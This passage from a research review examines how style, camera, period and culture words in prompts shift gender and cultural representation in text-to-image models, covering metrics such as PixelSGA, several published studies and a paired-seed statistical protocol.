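Suppose the picture is a Neoclassical portrait of a woman in a white dress. To calculate PixelSGA, the program shrinks it to a grid of 14 by 14 squares, then 7 by 7, 4 by 4, 2 by 2, and a single square with the picture's average colour. It makes each size in colour, in greyscale and in pure black and white, which gives 15 versions. Nobody could recognise the face at these sizes, but a bright dress or a dark room would still affect the brightness of the squares.

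OpenCLIP then turns each version into a list of numbers. The program finds the five most similar pictures among the other Neoclassical paintings, which it has shrunk in the same way, and labels the portrait with the majority gender of those five. It repeats this for every painting in the style. The balanced accuracy is the average of the share of women and the share of men that it labels correctly:

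$$\text{BA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{TPR}_{\text{women}} + \text{TPR}_{\text{men}}\right)$$

Guessing gives 0.50. For each resolution $r$, PixelSGA takes the highest accuracy among the three colour versions $\tau$, then averages over the five resolutions:

$$\text{PixelSGA} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{r} \max_{\tau} \text{BA}(r,\tau)$$

For the Neoclassical paintings, the accuracies are:

| Grid | Colour | Greyscale | Black and white | Highest |
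|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 × 14 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 7 × 7 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 4 × 4 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 2 × 2 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 1 × 1 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

The last column averages 0.69 (Riccio and colleagues report about 0.70). Even the average colour of a Neoclassical painting is enough to get the gender right 65% of the time.

MaskSGA uses the same classifier but hides the person. A detection program draws a box around each figure in the portrait. In one version, the program fills the box with a plain colour and leaves the background visible. In the other, it also fills the background with a second colour, so that only the size and position of the box remain. MaskSGA is the average of the two accuracies:

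$$\text{MaskSGA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{BA}_{\text{person hidden}} + \text{BA}_{\text{person and background hidden}}\right)$$

For Neoclassicism the two values are 0.65 and 0.62, which average about 0.64.

Both scores have weaknesses. PixelSGA is the highest of three accuracies, which raises it slightly even when the pictures contain no cue. For a style with 500 pictures, pure guessing could score about 0.52, and with fewer pictures it would score higher. The boxes used for MaskSGA covered only about 80% of the area that Riccio and colleagues had marked by hand as people, so part of a hat or skirt may remain visible. The shape of the box can also reveal clothing, since a wide skirt needs a wide box.

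### What the scores show

Neoclassicism and Art Nouveau had the strongest gender cues among the real paintings. Symbolism came closest to chance, with 0.52 on MaskSGA and 0.55 on PixelSGA. The table gives PixelSGA for eight of the styles and the average of all 19, calculated from the accuracies that Riccio and colleagues published.

| Style | Paintings | SD 3.5, simple prompts | Flux, simple prompts | SD 3.5, matched prompts | Flux, matched prompts |
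|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neoclassicism | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Art Nouveau | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Rococo | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Ukiyo-e | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Contemporary Realism | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Impressionism | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Baroque | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Symbolism | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
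| Average of 19 styles | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Under simple prompts, changing only the style word changed the PixelSGA score by more than sampling error can explain. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, it ranged from 0.63 for Cubism to 0.79 for Rococo. The two models had different extremes. The highest-scoring styles were Rococo, Romanticism and Baroque in Stable Diffusion 3.5, but Impressionism, Post-Impressionism and Contemporary Realism in Flux.

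Under matched prompts, Flux scored higher than the paintings on PixelSGA in all 19 styles. Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored higher in 15 styles and lower in Orientalism, Pop Art and Ukiyo-e. Rococo had the largest increase in both models.

Riccio and colleagues also compared the order of the styles, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. On PixelSGA, the order in the matched pictures resembled the order in the paintings, with a correlation of 0.61 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.81 for Flux. The two models' orders were even more similar to each other, with a correlation of 0.92.

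For MaskSGA, by contrast, the models' scores correlated weakly with those of the paintings (below 0.2 in absolute value) but strongly with each other (0.78). In Rococo, for example, MaskSGA rose from about 0.55 in the paintings to 0.71 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.68 in Flux. In Orientalism, it fell from 0.61 to 0.51 and 0.52, both close to chance.

### Why the two models agree

Both models may have learned from art history which colours each style uses for men and women, but learned how to arrange them from something else. That could be the general web pictures that both training sets probably contain.

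A simpler explanation is that both models received the same captions as prompts, which described the clothing, colours and lighting of the original painting. If a caption mentions a woman in a white dress by a sunlit window, both models will draw a bright picture, whatever they learned about Neoclassicism. A short caption has less room for details such as her size or position in the frame, so the layout is less likely to follow the painting.

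The simple prompts help separate these explanations because they contain the style word but no caption. In the published accuracies for those prompts, the agreement largely disappears. On PixelSGA, the rank correlation with the paintings is about 0.36 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 0.28 for Flux, and the correlation between the two models is about 0.06. On MaskSGA, the correlation between the models falls from 0.78 to about 0.13. With only 19 styles, a correlation below about 0.46 could easily arise by chance.

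Each style had only 500 simple-prompt pictures per model, so random error would weaken the correlations somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain a drop from 0.92 to 0.06. Much of the agreement under matched prompts therefore probably came from the captions. Style words change how strongly the pictured men and women differ, but there is little evidence that the change is proportional to the history of each style.

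The scores also can't show whether the paintings and the generated pictures have the same cues. Suppose the men in a style's paintings are mostly in dark rooms, while a model puts the women in dark rooms. Both sets would get a high PixelSGA, even though the model had reversed the convention. A better test would be to train the classifier on the paintings and apply it to the generated pictures. High accuracy would mean that the model had reproduced the painters' cues.

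The captions may add gender cues too. Qwen2-VL has its own tendencies in describing men and women, and Riccio and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes misidentifies what is in a painting. If it were more likely to mention a painting's flowers when the painting shows a woman, both generators would draw more flowers around women. To check this, a researcher could have people write captions for a few hundred of the paintings and see whether the scores change.

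### More uniform pictures can raise the score

Riccio and colleagues conclude that the models tend to amplify the gender cues of art history. But they compared the models' output with WikiArt rather than with the training images, which remain unpublished. The images from which the models learned "Rococo" may include photographs of furniture, wallpaper and costumes as well as eighteenth-century paintings.

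A higher score also doesn't have to mean a larger difference between men and women. Imagine that a classifier uses only brightness, and that pictures of women are on average 10 points brighter than pictures of men. If brightness follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in both groups, the best possible accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{10}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a varied set of paintings with a standard deviation of 20 points, the classifier would be right 60% of the time. In a more uniform set of generated pictures with a standard deviation of 5, it would be right 84% of the time, although the gap between the groups is exactly the same.

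The results fit this concern. Simple prompts differ by only a few words, so they should produce the most uniform pictures, and their average PixelSGA is 0.72. Matched prompts bring in the variety of thousands of paintings, and their averages are lower, at 0.65 and 0.67. The paintings themselves average 0.60. Captions also remove variety, because hundreds of different red dresses are all described as "a red dress".

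Uniformity is itself a presentation problem, because it means a model draws many women in much the same way. It needs a different remedy from an exaggerated difference between groups, but PixelSGA combines the two. Reporting the average difference between groups separately from the variation within each group would show which had changed.

OpenCLIP may also contribute. It was trained on LAION pictures, which resemble the training data of many generators more than they resemble old paintings, so it might detect cues more easily in generated pictures. Riccio and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis with Google's SigLIP, a similar network, and with ten neighbours instead of five. The three styles they compared stayed in the same order in each setting. This supports the ranking of styles, but it doesn't settle whether generated pictures score too high compared with paintings.

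Of the 19 styles, only Ukiyo-e, the Japanese tradition of woodblock prints and paintings, comes from outside Western art. (Orientalism is a Western way of painting the Middle East, North Africa and Asia.) In Ukiyo-e, Stable Diffusion 3.5's matched pictures had weaker cues than the originals, while Flux's had stronger ones. One tradition is too few to tell how either model handles non-Western styles in general.

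### Testing whether a style changes the shares

Every StyleGender prompt for a generated picture stated the person's gender, which fixed the number of women in advance. The dataset therefore measures differences in presentation, but it can't show whether "Rococo" makes a model draw more women.

It also has no prompts without a style word, so nobody can tell how much of a score comes from the style and how much from tendencies in the model's output under any prompt. For example, in the two commercial generators that Balestri tested with neutral photographic prompts, men had flatter, cooler or higher-contrast lighting more often than women did. A difference in lighting alone could raise PixelSGA.

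Somepalli and colleagues informally observed that most pictures showed women when they gave SDXL Turbo, a faster version of Stable Diffusion XL, prompts that named two artists but no subject. Each prompt began "A painting in the style of" and ended with the artists' names. They attribute the result to the usual subjects of the five artists they chose, who included Gustav Klimt and Roy Lichtenstein. Stable Diffusion XL drew mostly men when given plain prompts for occupations, so a style may be able to reverse a default. However, Somepalli and colleagues did not publish a count or run the same prompt without the artists, and a result from prompts with no subject may not apply to a prompt for a lawyer.

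A proper test would prompt for the same subject in three ways, such as "a lawyer", "a painting of a lawyer" and "a Rococo painting of a lawyer". The second prompt matters because the word "painting" may have its own effect. About 90 pictures per prompt would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 50% women. If a researcher tests 19 styles at the usual 5% level, about one will appear to have an effect by chance, so the researcher needs to use a stricter threshold or test the surprising styles again.

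The researcher should also check that the style appears in the pictures, because a model that fails to apply an unfamiliar style would wrongly seem unaffected by it. Somepalli and colleagues built a program that scores how closely a picture resembles an artist's work. They suggest a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and a score above 0.8 strongly indicates it is present. Face classifiers are trained mostly on photographs, so people should label at least a sample of the painted faces. The same design works for prompts that name a camera or a period, and for models that a developer has already corrected for plain prompts.

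### Models tuned for one style

A style can also come from the model itself. Developers and hobbyists fine-tune general models by training them further on smaller collections of images, such as anime drawings or ink sketches. This builds the style into the model's weights, so it affects every picture even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, compared 103 models released between August 2022 and December 2024. They gave each model prompts for 100 random objects, generated three pictures per prompt, and calculated three measures.

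Jaccard hallucination compares the objects in the prompt, $\mathcal{X}$, with the objects that a captioning program finds in the picture, $\mathcal{Y}$:

$$H_J = 1 - \frac{|\mathcal{X} \cap \mathcal{Y}|}{|\mathcal{X} \cup \mathcal{Y}|}$$

If the prompt describes an apple on a table and the caption includes an apple, a table and a bowl, two of the three objects match, so $H_J$ is 0.33. The model's score is the average $H_J$ over its 300 pictures.

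Distribution bias, $B_D$, concerns objects that the prompt didn't ask for. Vice and colleagues count how often each one appears, sort the counts from highest to lowest, rescale them to run from 1 to 0, and calculate the area under the resulting curve. If four extra objects appear 10, 9, 8 and 1 times, the area is about 2.2. If they appear 25, 2, 2 and 1 times, one object dominates and the area is only 0.6, so a lower value indicates more bias. The area also grows with the number of different extra objects, so a model can improve its $B_D$ by adding a wide variety of them.

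The miss rate, $M_G$, measures how often a separate classifier fails to recognise the requested object in the picture. A combined score brings the three together, and higher values mean more bias:

$$B_{\log} = -\left(\ln B_D + \ln(1-H_J) + \ln(1-M_G)\right)$$

The table shows the averages for each type of model.

| Type of model | Distribution bias (low = more biased) | Hallucination | Miss rate | Combined score |
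|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 10.8 | 0.52 | 0.2% | −1.60 |
| Photorealistic | 11.1 | 0.54 | 0.04% | −1.59 |
| Art | 10.0 | 0.62 | 5.4% | −1.16 |
| Animation and anime | 10.4 | 0.60 | 8.3% | −1.15 |

Vice and colleagues conclude that art and anime models are more biased than general ones, and that the gap has grown over time. Judging by the averages, hallucination accounts for roughly three fifths of the gap. Distribution bias, the measure closest to what people usually mean by skew, accounts for about a fifth of the gap in art models and a tenth in anime models.

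Some of the gap comes from a few extreme models that draw certain characters whatever the prompt asks for. One anime model missed the requested object 79% of the time. Art models varied widely, and one of them, Inkpunk, had the lowest combined score of all 103 models. The miss rate may also penalise style itself, because a classifier can fail to recognise a heavily stylised apple that a person would identify at once.

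None of the three measures records anyone's gender or skin tone, and the prompts asked for objects, so the study provides very little evidence about social bias. A model that drew every lawyer as a man could get an excellent score. If a model added a young woman to every picture of an apple, the measures would partly register the addition, but the published scores don't show which extra objects appeared. The study found that models tuned for a style follow prompts less closely. Testing whether they also skew the people they draw would require prompts about people.

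In *INFELM*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025) used such prompts, including "A doctor", "A thief" and "An attractive person". They found base Stable Diffusion less biased than variants of RealisticVision, a model tuned for photographic realism. Openjourney v4, tuned towards the look of the Midjourney service, had the least skin-tone bias but a relatively high gender bias, so tuning doesn't push every kind of bias in the same direction. The skin-tone results need some caution because Jin and colleagues trained part of their skin-tone classifier on faces generated by RealisticVision, and it may work better on those than on other models' faces.

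### Community style models

Most style-tuned models come from hobbyists, who share them on sites such as CivitAI. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, tested the site's ten most downloaded standalone models with the one-word prompts "woman" and "man". They used the same starting noise and settings for every model, and included two general models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, for comparison. In the community models' images, the women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. The general models also depicted men and women differently, but less so.

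This is a large difference in presentation, but the evidence is thin because it rests on a few example pictures, which can't show how often any one model produces nudity. The ten models are also not independent, since most of them descend from the same two general models. Repeating the test with 100 different starts per prompt would be easy.

Wagner and Cetinic also studied the pictures users shared on the site. In a sample of 40,636, a classifier found 6.24 women for every man. It estimated an average age of 24 for the women and 31 for the men. These figures describe what people chose to make and share, so they don't show the models' defaults. The classifier may also have counted some cartoon characters as people, and its age estimates are less reliable for cartoons.

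The training captions may explain how a style becomes linked to a way of showing women. About 94% of the items on CivitAI are adapters, small add-on files that change a general model's output. Hobbyists train them on captioned pictures and usually get the captions from an automatic tagger. Wagner and Cetinic examined the 40,000 most downloaded items and could identify the tagger for about 11,000. More than 70% of these had tags in the vocabulary of Danbooru, an anime image board with many sexually explicit tags and few for art history. About half of the items with readable captions contained at least one tag from Danbooru's "sex" category.

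Even among the most popular style adapters, many were labelled "female". Of all the models labelled "woman", 21% were also labelled "sexy", compared with 1.3% of the adapters labelled "man". An adapter downloaded for its drawing style may therefore have learned that style from sexualised pictures. Wagner and Cetinic did not train adapters on the same pictures with different taggers, so they did not measure how much the captions contribute. The pictures that hobbyists select could produce the same effect with any captions.

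## Testing camera words, word order, period and culture

StyleGender's prompts specified each person's gender, but other studies left gender or ethnicity unspecified and varied the words around the subject. In one, changing a phrase shifted the share of women in the images by more than 30 percentage points.

### Four ways to photograph an attorney

In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024) gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 four prompts for each of 62 occupations. They generated 500 pictures per prompt and used CLIP to label gender. They mainly wanted to compare the model with its training data, but their results for attorneys also show how much a prompt's wording matters.

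| Prompt | Share of women |
|---|---|
| A photo of the face of an attorney | 42.8% |
| A portrait photo of an attorney | 9.4% |
| A photo of an attorney smiling | 43.1% |
| A photo of an attorney at work | 65.1% |

With 500 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for the portrait prompt is about 7% to 12%. Seshadri and colleagues kept only pictures with a single face and a high-confidence gender label, so the actual counts are below 500. But even 100 pictures per prompt would distinguish the portrait prompt from the other three.

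Each phrase may draw on a different kind of web picture. "Portrait photo" resembles the captions of official portraits, which often show judges, politicians and senior partners. "At work" resembles the captions of stock photographs, in which hired models pose in offices. "The face of" suggests a close-up but no particular occasion. Counting the matching captions in the training data could test these guesses. "Smiling" gives almost the same result as "the face of", though one might expect it to add women.

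The four prompts didn't include "A photo of an attorney" with nothing added, so it is unclear whether "portrait" made women less common, the other phrases made them more common, or both. The single-face rule may also have affected the "at work" prompt more than the others, because office scenes often contain several people or nobody facing the camera.

In the small test by Fraser and colleagues, "portrait of a person" mostly gave women, so "portrait" doesn't favour men for every subject. The effect of a camera word probably depends on the subject, and what it does for attorneys may not carry over to nurses. Seshadri and colleagues recommend using several prompts in every evaluation. The results should also be reported separately for each prompt, because the 40.1% average for the four attorney prompts hides individual results of 9.4% and 65.1%.

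### When word order reverses the result

In *Can Prompt Modifiers Control Bias?*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2024) moved the name of a group from the start of the prompt to the end. They generated 50 pictures per prompt with an unspecified version of Stable Diffusion and labelled them by hand.

| Group named first | Result | Group named last | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black monk | 50 Black | Monk who is black | 50 Asian |
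| A Hispanic family celebrating Lunar New Year | 50 Hispanic | Lunar New Year celebration by a Hispanic family | 49 Asian, 1 Hispanic |
| A female Korean soldier | 42 women, 8 cut off | A Korean soldier who is female | 48 men, 2 cut off |
| A woman American football player | 36 women, 14 ambiguous | An American football player who is a woman | 45 men, 5 women |
| A woman pastor | 50 women | A pastor who is a woman | 46 women, 4 men |
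| A Black male housekeeper | 50 Black men | A male housekeeper who is black | 50 Black men |

A possible cause is that CLIP's text encoder processes a prompt from left to right. In "monk who is black", the numbers for "monk" can't depend on "black", which comes later, so they carry the word's usual associations. That can't be the whole explanation, because "pastor who is a woman" worked in 46 of 50 pictures. Perhaps the model associates monks with Asian men more strongly than it associates pastors with men.

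The paired prompts also differ in wording, not just order. "Black monk" is shorter than "monk who is black", and "celebrating" became "celebration by". A better test of word order would move a phrase without changing the other words.

Shin and colleagues also tested DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT, which rewrites prompts, and Adobe's Firefly. DALL-E 3 drew 17 Black monks in 33 pictures for "Black monk" but only 3 in 53 for "monk who is black". Firefly drew a Hispanic family at Lunar New Year in nearly every picture with either wording. The models tested were those available in early 2024, and newer systems that use language models as text encoders may handle word order better.

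The prompts named the group, so the experiment measures whether a model follows an explicit request, not which people it draws by default. It is still relevant to tests of style because "a Baroque painting of a lawyer" and "a lawyer, Baroque style" may produce different people, so a researcher should try both.

### A period is also a style

*Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) introduced HistVis, a set of 30,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux.1 Schnell. The prompts combined 100 everyday activities with ten periods, as in "A person listening to music in the 18th century". Each model made ten pictures per combination.

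To find out which medium each model used by default, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić trained a classifier on WikiArt pictures. It recognises drawings, engravings, illustrations, paintings and photographs, and was right for 89% of its test pictures. They relabelled photographs with almost no colour as monochrome. Their measure, Visual Style Dominance, is the share of the most common style $s$ among the pictures that model $m$ makes for period $t$:

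$$\text{VSD}(m,t) = \max_s P_m(s \mid t)$$

The table gives the most common style and its share for six of the periods.

| Period | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 3 | Flux.1 Schnell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | engraving, 93% | painting, 86% | painting, 88% |
| 19th century | engraving, 61% | painting, 64% | painting, 58% |
| 1910s | monochrome, 73% | monochrome, 82% | monochrome, 75% |
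| 1950s | monochrome, 66% | monochrome, 54% | monochrome, 50% |
| 1990s | illustration, 50% | photograph, 96% | photograph, 95% |
| 21st century | illustration, 83% | photograph, 94% | photograph, 84% |

None of these prompts named a medium. The defaults were also hard to override. When De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić told Stable Diffusion XL to make photorealistic pictures and avoid monochrome, 83% of its pictures of the seventeenth century were still engravings. Its pictures of the 1910s had been mostly monochrome, but with the new instructions 78% were paintings.

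Adding "in the 17th century" to a prompt therefore changes the medium as well as the period. If more men appear, the cause could be the century or the engravings. A researcher could separate the two effects by requesting both a photograph and an engraving for each of the seventeenth and twenty-first centuries, then checking that the images are in the requested medium.

The subject of a prompt can also affect the medium of the image. Shin and colleagues noticed that Stable Diffusion produced mostly black-and-white images for "Korean soldier", although the prompt contained no date.

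De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić also compared the people in the pictures with demographic estimates from the language model GPT-4o. Flux generated more men than estimated for most activities, including cooking, for which GPT-4o estimated mostly women until the twentieth century. For education in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, Flux generated mostly women, while GPT-4o estimated mostly men. White people were generally overrepresented, though less so in pictures of the twenty-first century. However, pictures of religion and agriculture showed unusually many people of other races.

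The estimates are a weak baseline. On average they were within about 5 points of real statistics, but only for education, agriculture and work. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić could check geography only by continent, and they couldn't check race. The prompts also don't name a country, and most farmers in the seventeenth century lived in Asia, so it isn't clear what a typical "person farming in the 17th century" should look like.

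The face classifier adds more uncertainty. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić discarded its less confident labels, which might have removed more faces from engravings than from photographs. A second classifier gave the same gender label for 96% of a sample, but two classifiers trained on photographs could make the same mistakes.

A comparison of the same activity across periods in one model would need no historical baseline. In Flux's education pictures, women were most prominent in the early centuries, which suggests that a period word doesn't simply bring back the gender roles of its time. The activity may matter more. In some pictures, people listening to music in the eighteenth century wore headphones, and the study's automated check flagged anachronisms in 25% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of the 1930s. (The check agreed with human judges 75% of the time.)

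### Countries, festivals and religions

When a prompt names no country, current open models tend to draw something that looks American. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested five of them, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flux.1 Schnell and Qwen-Image. The prompts covered 36 topics, such as chefs, houses and religious rituals, in six countries and with no country named. Each prompt had a traditional, a modern and an undated version.

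The study sorted each model's pictures into clusters by visual similarity and compared how two sets of pictures were spread over the clusters. Pictures from prompts that named no country were closest to those for the United States, with an average similarity of 0.892. The scores for China and Korea (0.888) and for Kenya and Nigeria (0.864) were almost as high, so a score near 0.9 doesn't mean that two sets are interchangeable. Such a score may partly reflect how poorly the models distinguish countries on the same continent.

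The American and no-country pictures also tended to look modern in all five models. *Exposing Blindspots* checked this by shuffling the labels many times to see how often chance alone would produce such a result, and corrected for testing several countries.

*Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) found stronger defaults in the older Stable Diffusion 1.5. People labelled more than 50 pictures for each of 160 topics. All the wedding pictures and 94% of the holiday and funeral pictures had Western settings, and 83% of the pictures for religious prompts, such as "a place of worship", had Christian associations.

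Adjectives also changed the setting. When prompts described a place as rich, beautiful or peaceful, 99% of the pictures were Western, compared with about 62% of Google Images results for the same prompts. When prompts described a place as poor, ugly or underdeveloped, 33% of the pictures were Western and 37% were African.

The same words can have opposite effects in two models. Porikli and Porikli found that in Stable Diffusion 1.5, white people appeared in 90% of the pictures for positive family descriptions, such as "a loving family", but only 29% for negative ones, such as "a divorced family". In Flux, the share rose from 90% for positive descriptions to 95% for negative ones. The Flux results avoid linking negative descriptions to people who aren't white mainly because nearly everyone in the pictures is white. The study gave no confidence intervals and excluded abstract or distorted pictures,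 so small differences between groups are weak evidence.

Naming a culture replaces the default, but often with a few stock symbols. *Culture in Action* (2025) found exaggerated elements such as swimwear, flags and favelas in pictures of Brazilian celebrations, and chandeliers and croissants in pictures of French meals. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) found the same pattern with religion. Christian characters were shown with a cross, Mormon characters with a white shirt and tie, and Jewish characters with a kippah. The associations persisted when the output format changed.

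Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, had DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview depict 206 nationalities in five everyday activities. People wore traditional clothes in 28.4% of the pictures, and some of these clothes were impractical for the activity. The study generated 2,060 pictures, one for each combination of nationality, activity and model, which supports the overall figure but provides very little evidence about any one country.

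Some of these clichés come from words added by automatic prompt revision, which act as a style prompt the user didn't write. In one of the two systems, the revised prompt contained "traditional" for 50.3% of the pictures with traditional clothes and 16.6% of the others. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) compared original and revised prompts directly. With a Flux model, revision raised the frequency of "jack", as in Union Jack, from about 12% to 40% for the United Kingdom, and of "desert" from 0% to 14% for Australia.

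Clichés are only one way that image generators can miss a culture's expectations. *CulturalFrames* (2025) used prompts about greetings, etiquette, important dates, religion and family life, and found that models failed to meet cultural expectations 44% of the time. Stereotypes were a particular problem for Japan and Iran.

Naming a country can change an image's medium. *Exposing Blindspots* also tested two image-editing models with instructions to transform a picture into, for example, "the Nigerian style". The models often produced drawings or paintings for countries other than the United States, but kept American versions photographic. This finding is based on visual inspection, and the paper gives no count. The word "style" may have encouraged the models to paint, but the American instruction included it too.

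### Long scenarios

*Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o* (Ferreira, 2025), an exploratory study done in 2024, found that longer prompts increased the model's reliance on defaults, even though they leave less for it to fill in. ChatGPT-4o wrote scenarios of three to five sentences about pastors, rappers, judges and poets, without names or demographic details. Half were neutral in tone and half slightly negative. ChatGPT then turned each scenario into a prompt for DALL-E 3, which made one picture per scenario, or 20 per occupation.

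All 20 pastors and all 20 judges were white men. Sixteen of the poets were men and 19 were white. The rappers were all men, and 13 of them were white. The tone made little difference except among rappers, where white subjects fell from eight in ten to five in ten. Women and people of other races appeared more often in the background. Seventeen of the 20 pastor pictures included a woman who wasn't the main subject.

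Ferreira suggests that long prompts bypass the measures OpenAI uses to vary the people in its pictures. The setting may also matter, since the only poet who wasn't white performed at a "cultural festival", which DALL-E 3 drew with what looked like Indian musicians and dancers.

However, Ferreira compared the results with an earlier study of DALL-E Mini, a much weaker model, rather than with short prompts in the same system. ChatGPT also received ten scenarios at a time, and Ferreira noticed that repeating a task within one conversation made the people in the images less varied. The uniformity could therefore come from the batches rather than the length of the prompts. Running each scenario in a new conversation, and comparing it with a short prompt such as "a judge", would separate the two effects.

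### Searching for wording that brings a skew back

Researchers can test only the phrases they think of. Bias-Guided Prompt Search (BGPS), the system by Plitsis and colleagues whose results for "intense focus" appeared earlier, looks for others automatically. For a prompt $s$ and a target attribute $a$, such as "male", it maximises

$$J(a,s) = \log P(s) + \lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(A=a \mid \text{noise}_i, s)\right)$$

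The first term is high when a language model scores the prompt as natural. The second is high when the image model is likely, on average over $K$ random starts, to generate the target group. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts.

The search builds a prompt one token at a time:

1. The prompt starts with fixed words, such as "A photo of a person working as a". A language model, which has instructions not to mention gender, proposes continuations.
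2. For each of 100 candidates, the image model works on ten half-finished pictures. A small classifier uses the network's internal activity to estimate whether each will show a man.
3. The program scores the candidates with the formula, keeps the best ten and extends them by another token.
4. It stops when the prompts are complete or have 20 new tokens, and returns the one with the highest score.

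Plitsis and colleagues then used a language model to remove prompts that revealed the gender, generated ten pictures from each remaining prompt, and labelled them with a separate classifier.

They ran the search on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two debiased versions of it. In one, developers had fine-tuned the text encoder to balance the people in the pictures. The other uses DiffLens, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it generates a picture. The table shows the share of men under four kinds of prompt, with $\lambda = 100$ for the search.

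| Prompts | Original model | Fine-tuned | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard occupation prompts | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Language model alone | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Language model told to favour men | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| BGPS, searching for men | 91% | 76% | 67% |

The fine-tuned model was balanced under the standard prompts, but the share of men rose to 76% under the prompts from the search. This is an example of re-emergence, in which a skew that developers had corrected under plain prompts returns under different wording. Asking a language model to write prompts that favour men worked almost as well on the fine-tuned model, and the 3-point difference is within the margin of error. The search clearly outperformed the language model only on the DiffLens version.

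The table also overstates the effect of wording, because the search could choose the occupation. The search's prompts for men often described engineers, musicians and mechanics, while the standard prompts mixed occupations associated with men and women. To isolate the wording, Plitsis and colleagues tested the original model with prompts for six fixed occupations. The share of women among engineers rose from 21% with the language model alone to 68% with the search, and among nurses from 52% to 87%. The share of men among artists rose from 62% to 77%. They didn't publish the same test for the debiased models, which would measure re-emergence most directly.

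Some prompts were less neutral than intended. One described an engineer serving cake in a red dress, and another contained the word "her". If such prompts stayed in the final set, part of the increase came from gender cues rather than from hidden associations.

The search was less successful for other groups. When it targeted women, the fine-tuned model produced 42% women, compared with 51% under standard prompts. When it targeted white people, the same model produced 40%, compared with 48% when the language model had no guidance. In Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, telling a language model to favour a gender worked better than the search, although Plitsis and colleagues used only one random start per candidate for these models to save computation.

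The prompts may also help reduce bias. In an experiment they call preliminary, Plitsis and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model further on prompts from the search. When they searched it again, the share of men was 47%, compared with 71% for a version trained further on standard prompts.

### A protocol for paired prompts

To measure the effect of a style phrase, a researcher should keep the subject, model, picture size and sampler settings fixed and use the same seeds with and without the phrase. This pairs each picture with one made the same way except for the phrase, which removes some of the random variation between the two sets.

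This example uses invented numbers to show how to test the phrase "35mm film". A researcher generates 200 pictures from "a photo of a lawyer" and 200 from "a 35mm film photo of a lawyer", using the same 200 seeds for both prompts. People who don't know which prompt produced each picture then label the lawyers.

| | Woman with "35mm film" | Man with "35mm film" |
|---|---|---|
| **Woman without it** | 50 | 10 |
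| **Man without it** | 34 | 106 |

Women make up 60 of the 200 lawyers (30%) without the phrase and 84 (42%) with it. Only the 44 seeds where the gender changed bear on the difference. If $b$ is the number that changed from woman to man, $c$ the number that changed from man to woman, and $n$ the number of seeds, the difference and its approximate 95% confidence interval are

$$\frac{c-b}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}}{n}$$

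With $b = 10$ and $c = 34$, the phrase raises the share of women by 12 points, with an interval of about 6 to 18. Without the pairing, the interval would be about 3 to 21.

If the phrase had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 34 to 10 (the p-value) would be about 0.0004.

Suppose the researcher tests ten phrases and gets p-values of 0.0004, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.030, 0.045, 0.21, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.88. Six are below the usual limit of 0.05, but ten tests call for a stricter one. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which *Exposing Blindspots* also used, limits the expected share of false discoveries. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the one in position $k$ with

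$$\frac{k}{10} \times 0.05$$

The fourth-lowest p-value, 0.018, is below its limit of 0.020, and none of the higher ones is below its own limit. The method therefore accepts the four phrases with the lowest p-values, including "35mm film". Bonferroni, a stricter method, compares every p-value with 0.005 and would accept only two phrases.

The researcher should also test a phrase that should have no effect, such as "file number 12". If it raises the share of women by 10 points, the model is reacting to almost any extra words, and the 12-point rise for "35mm film" is weak evidence of an effect of film. If it changes nothing, the researcher can then retest the four accepted phrases with new seeds, with other subjects and at the end of the prompt. An effect that appears only for lawyers, or only when the phrase comes first, comes from that combination of words and not from the camera style.

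## Counting who is in the training data, and how well that predicts the output

To test guesses such as the one about official portraits of attorneys, a researcher needs to know who appears in the training pictures and which words go with them.

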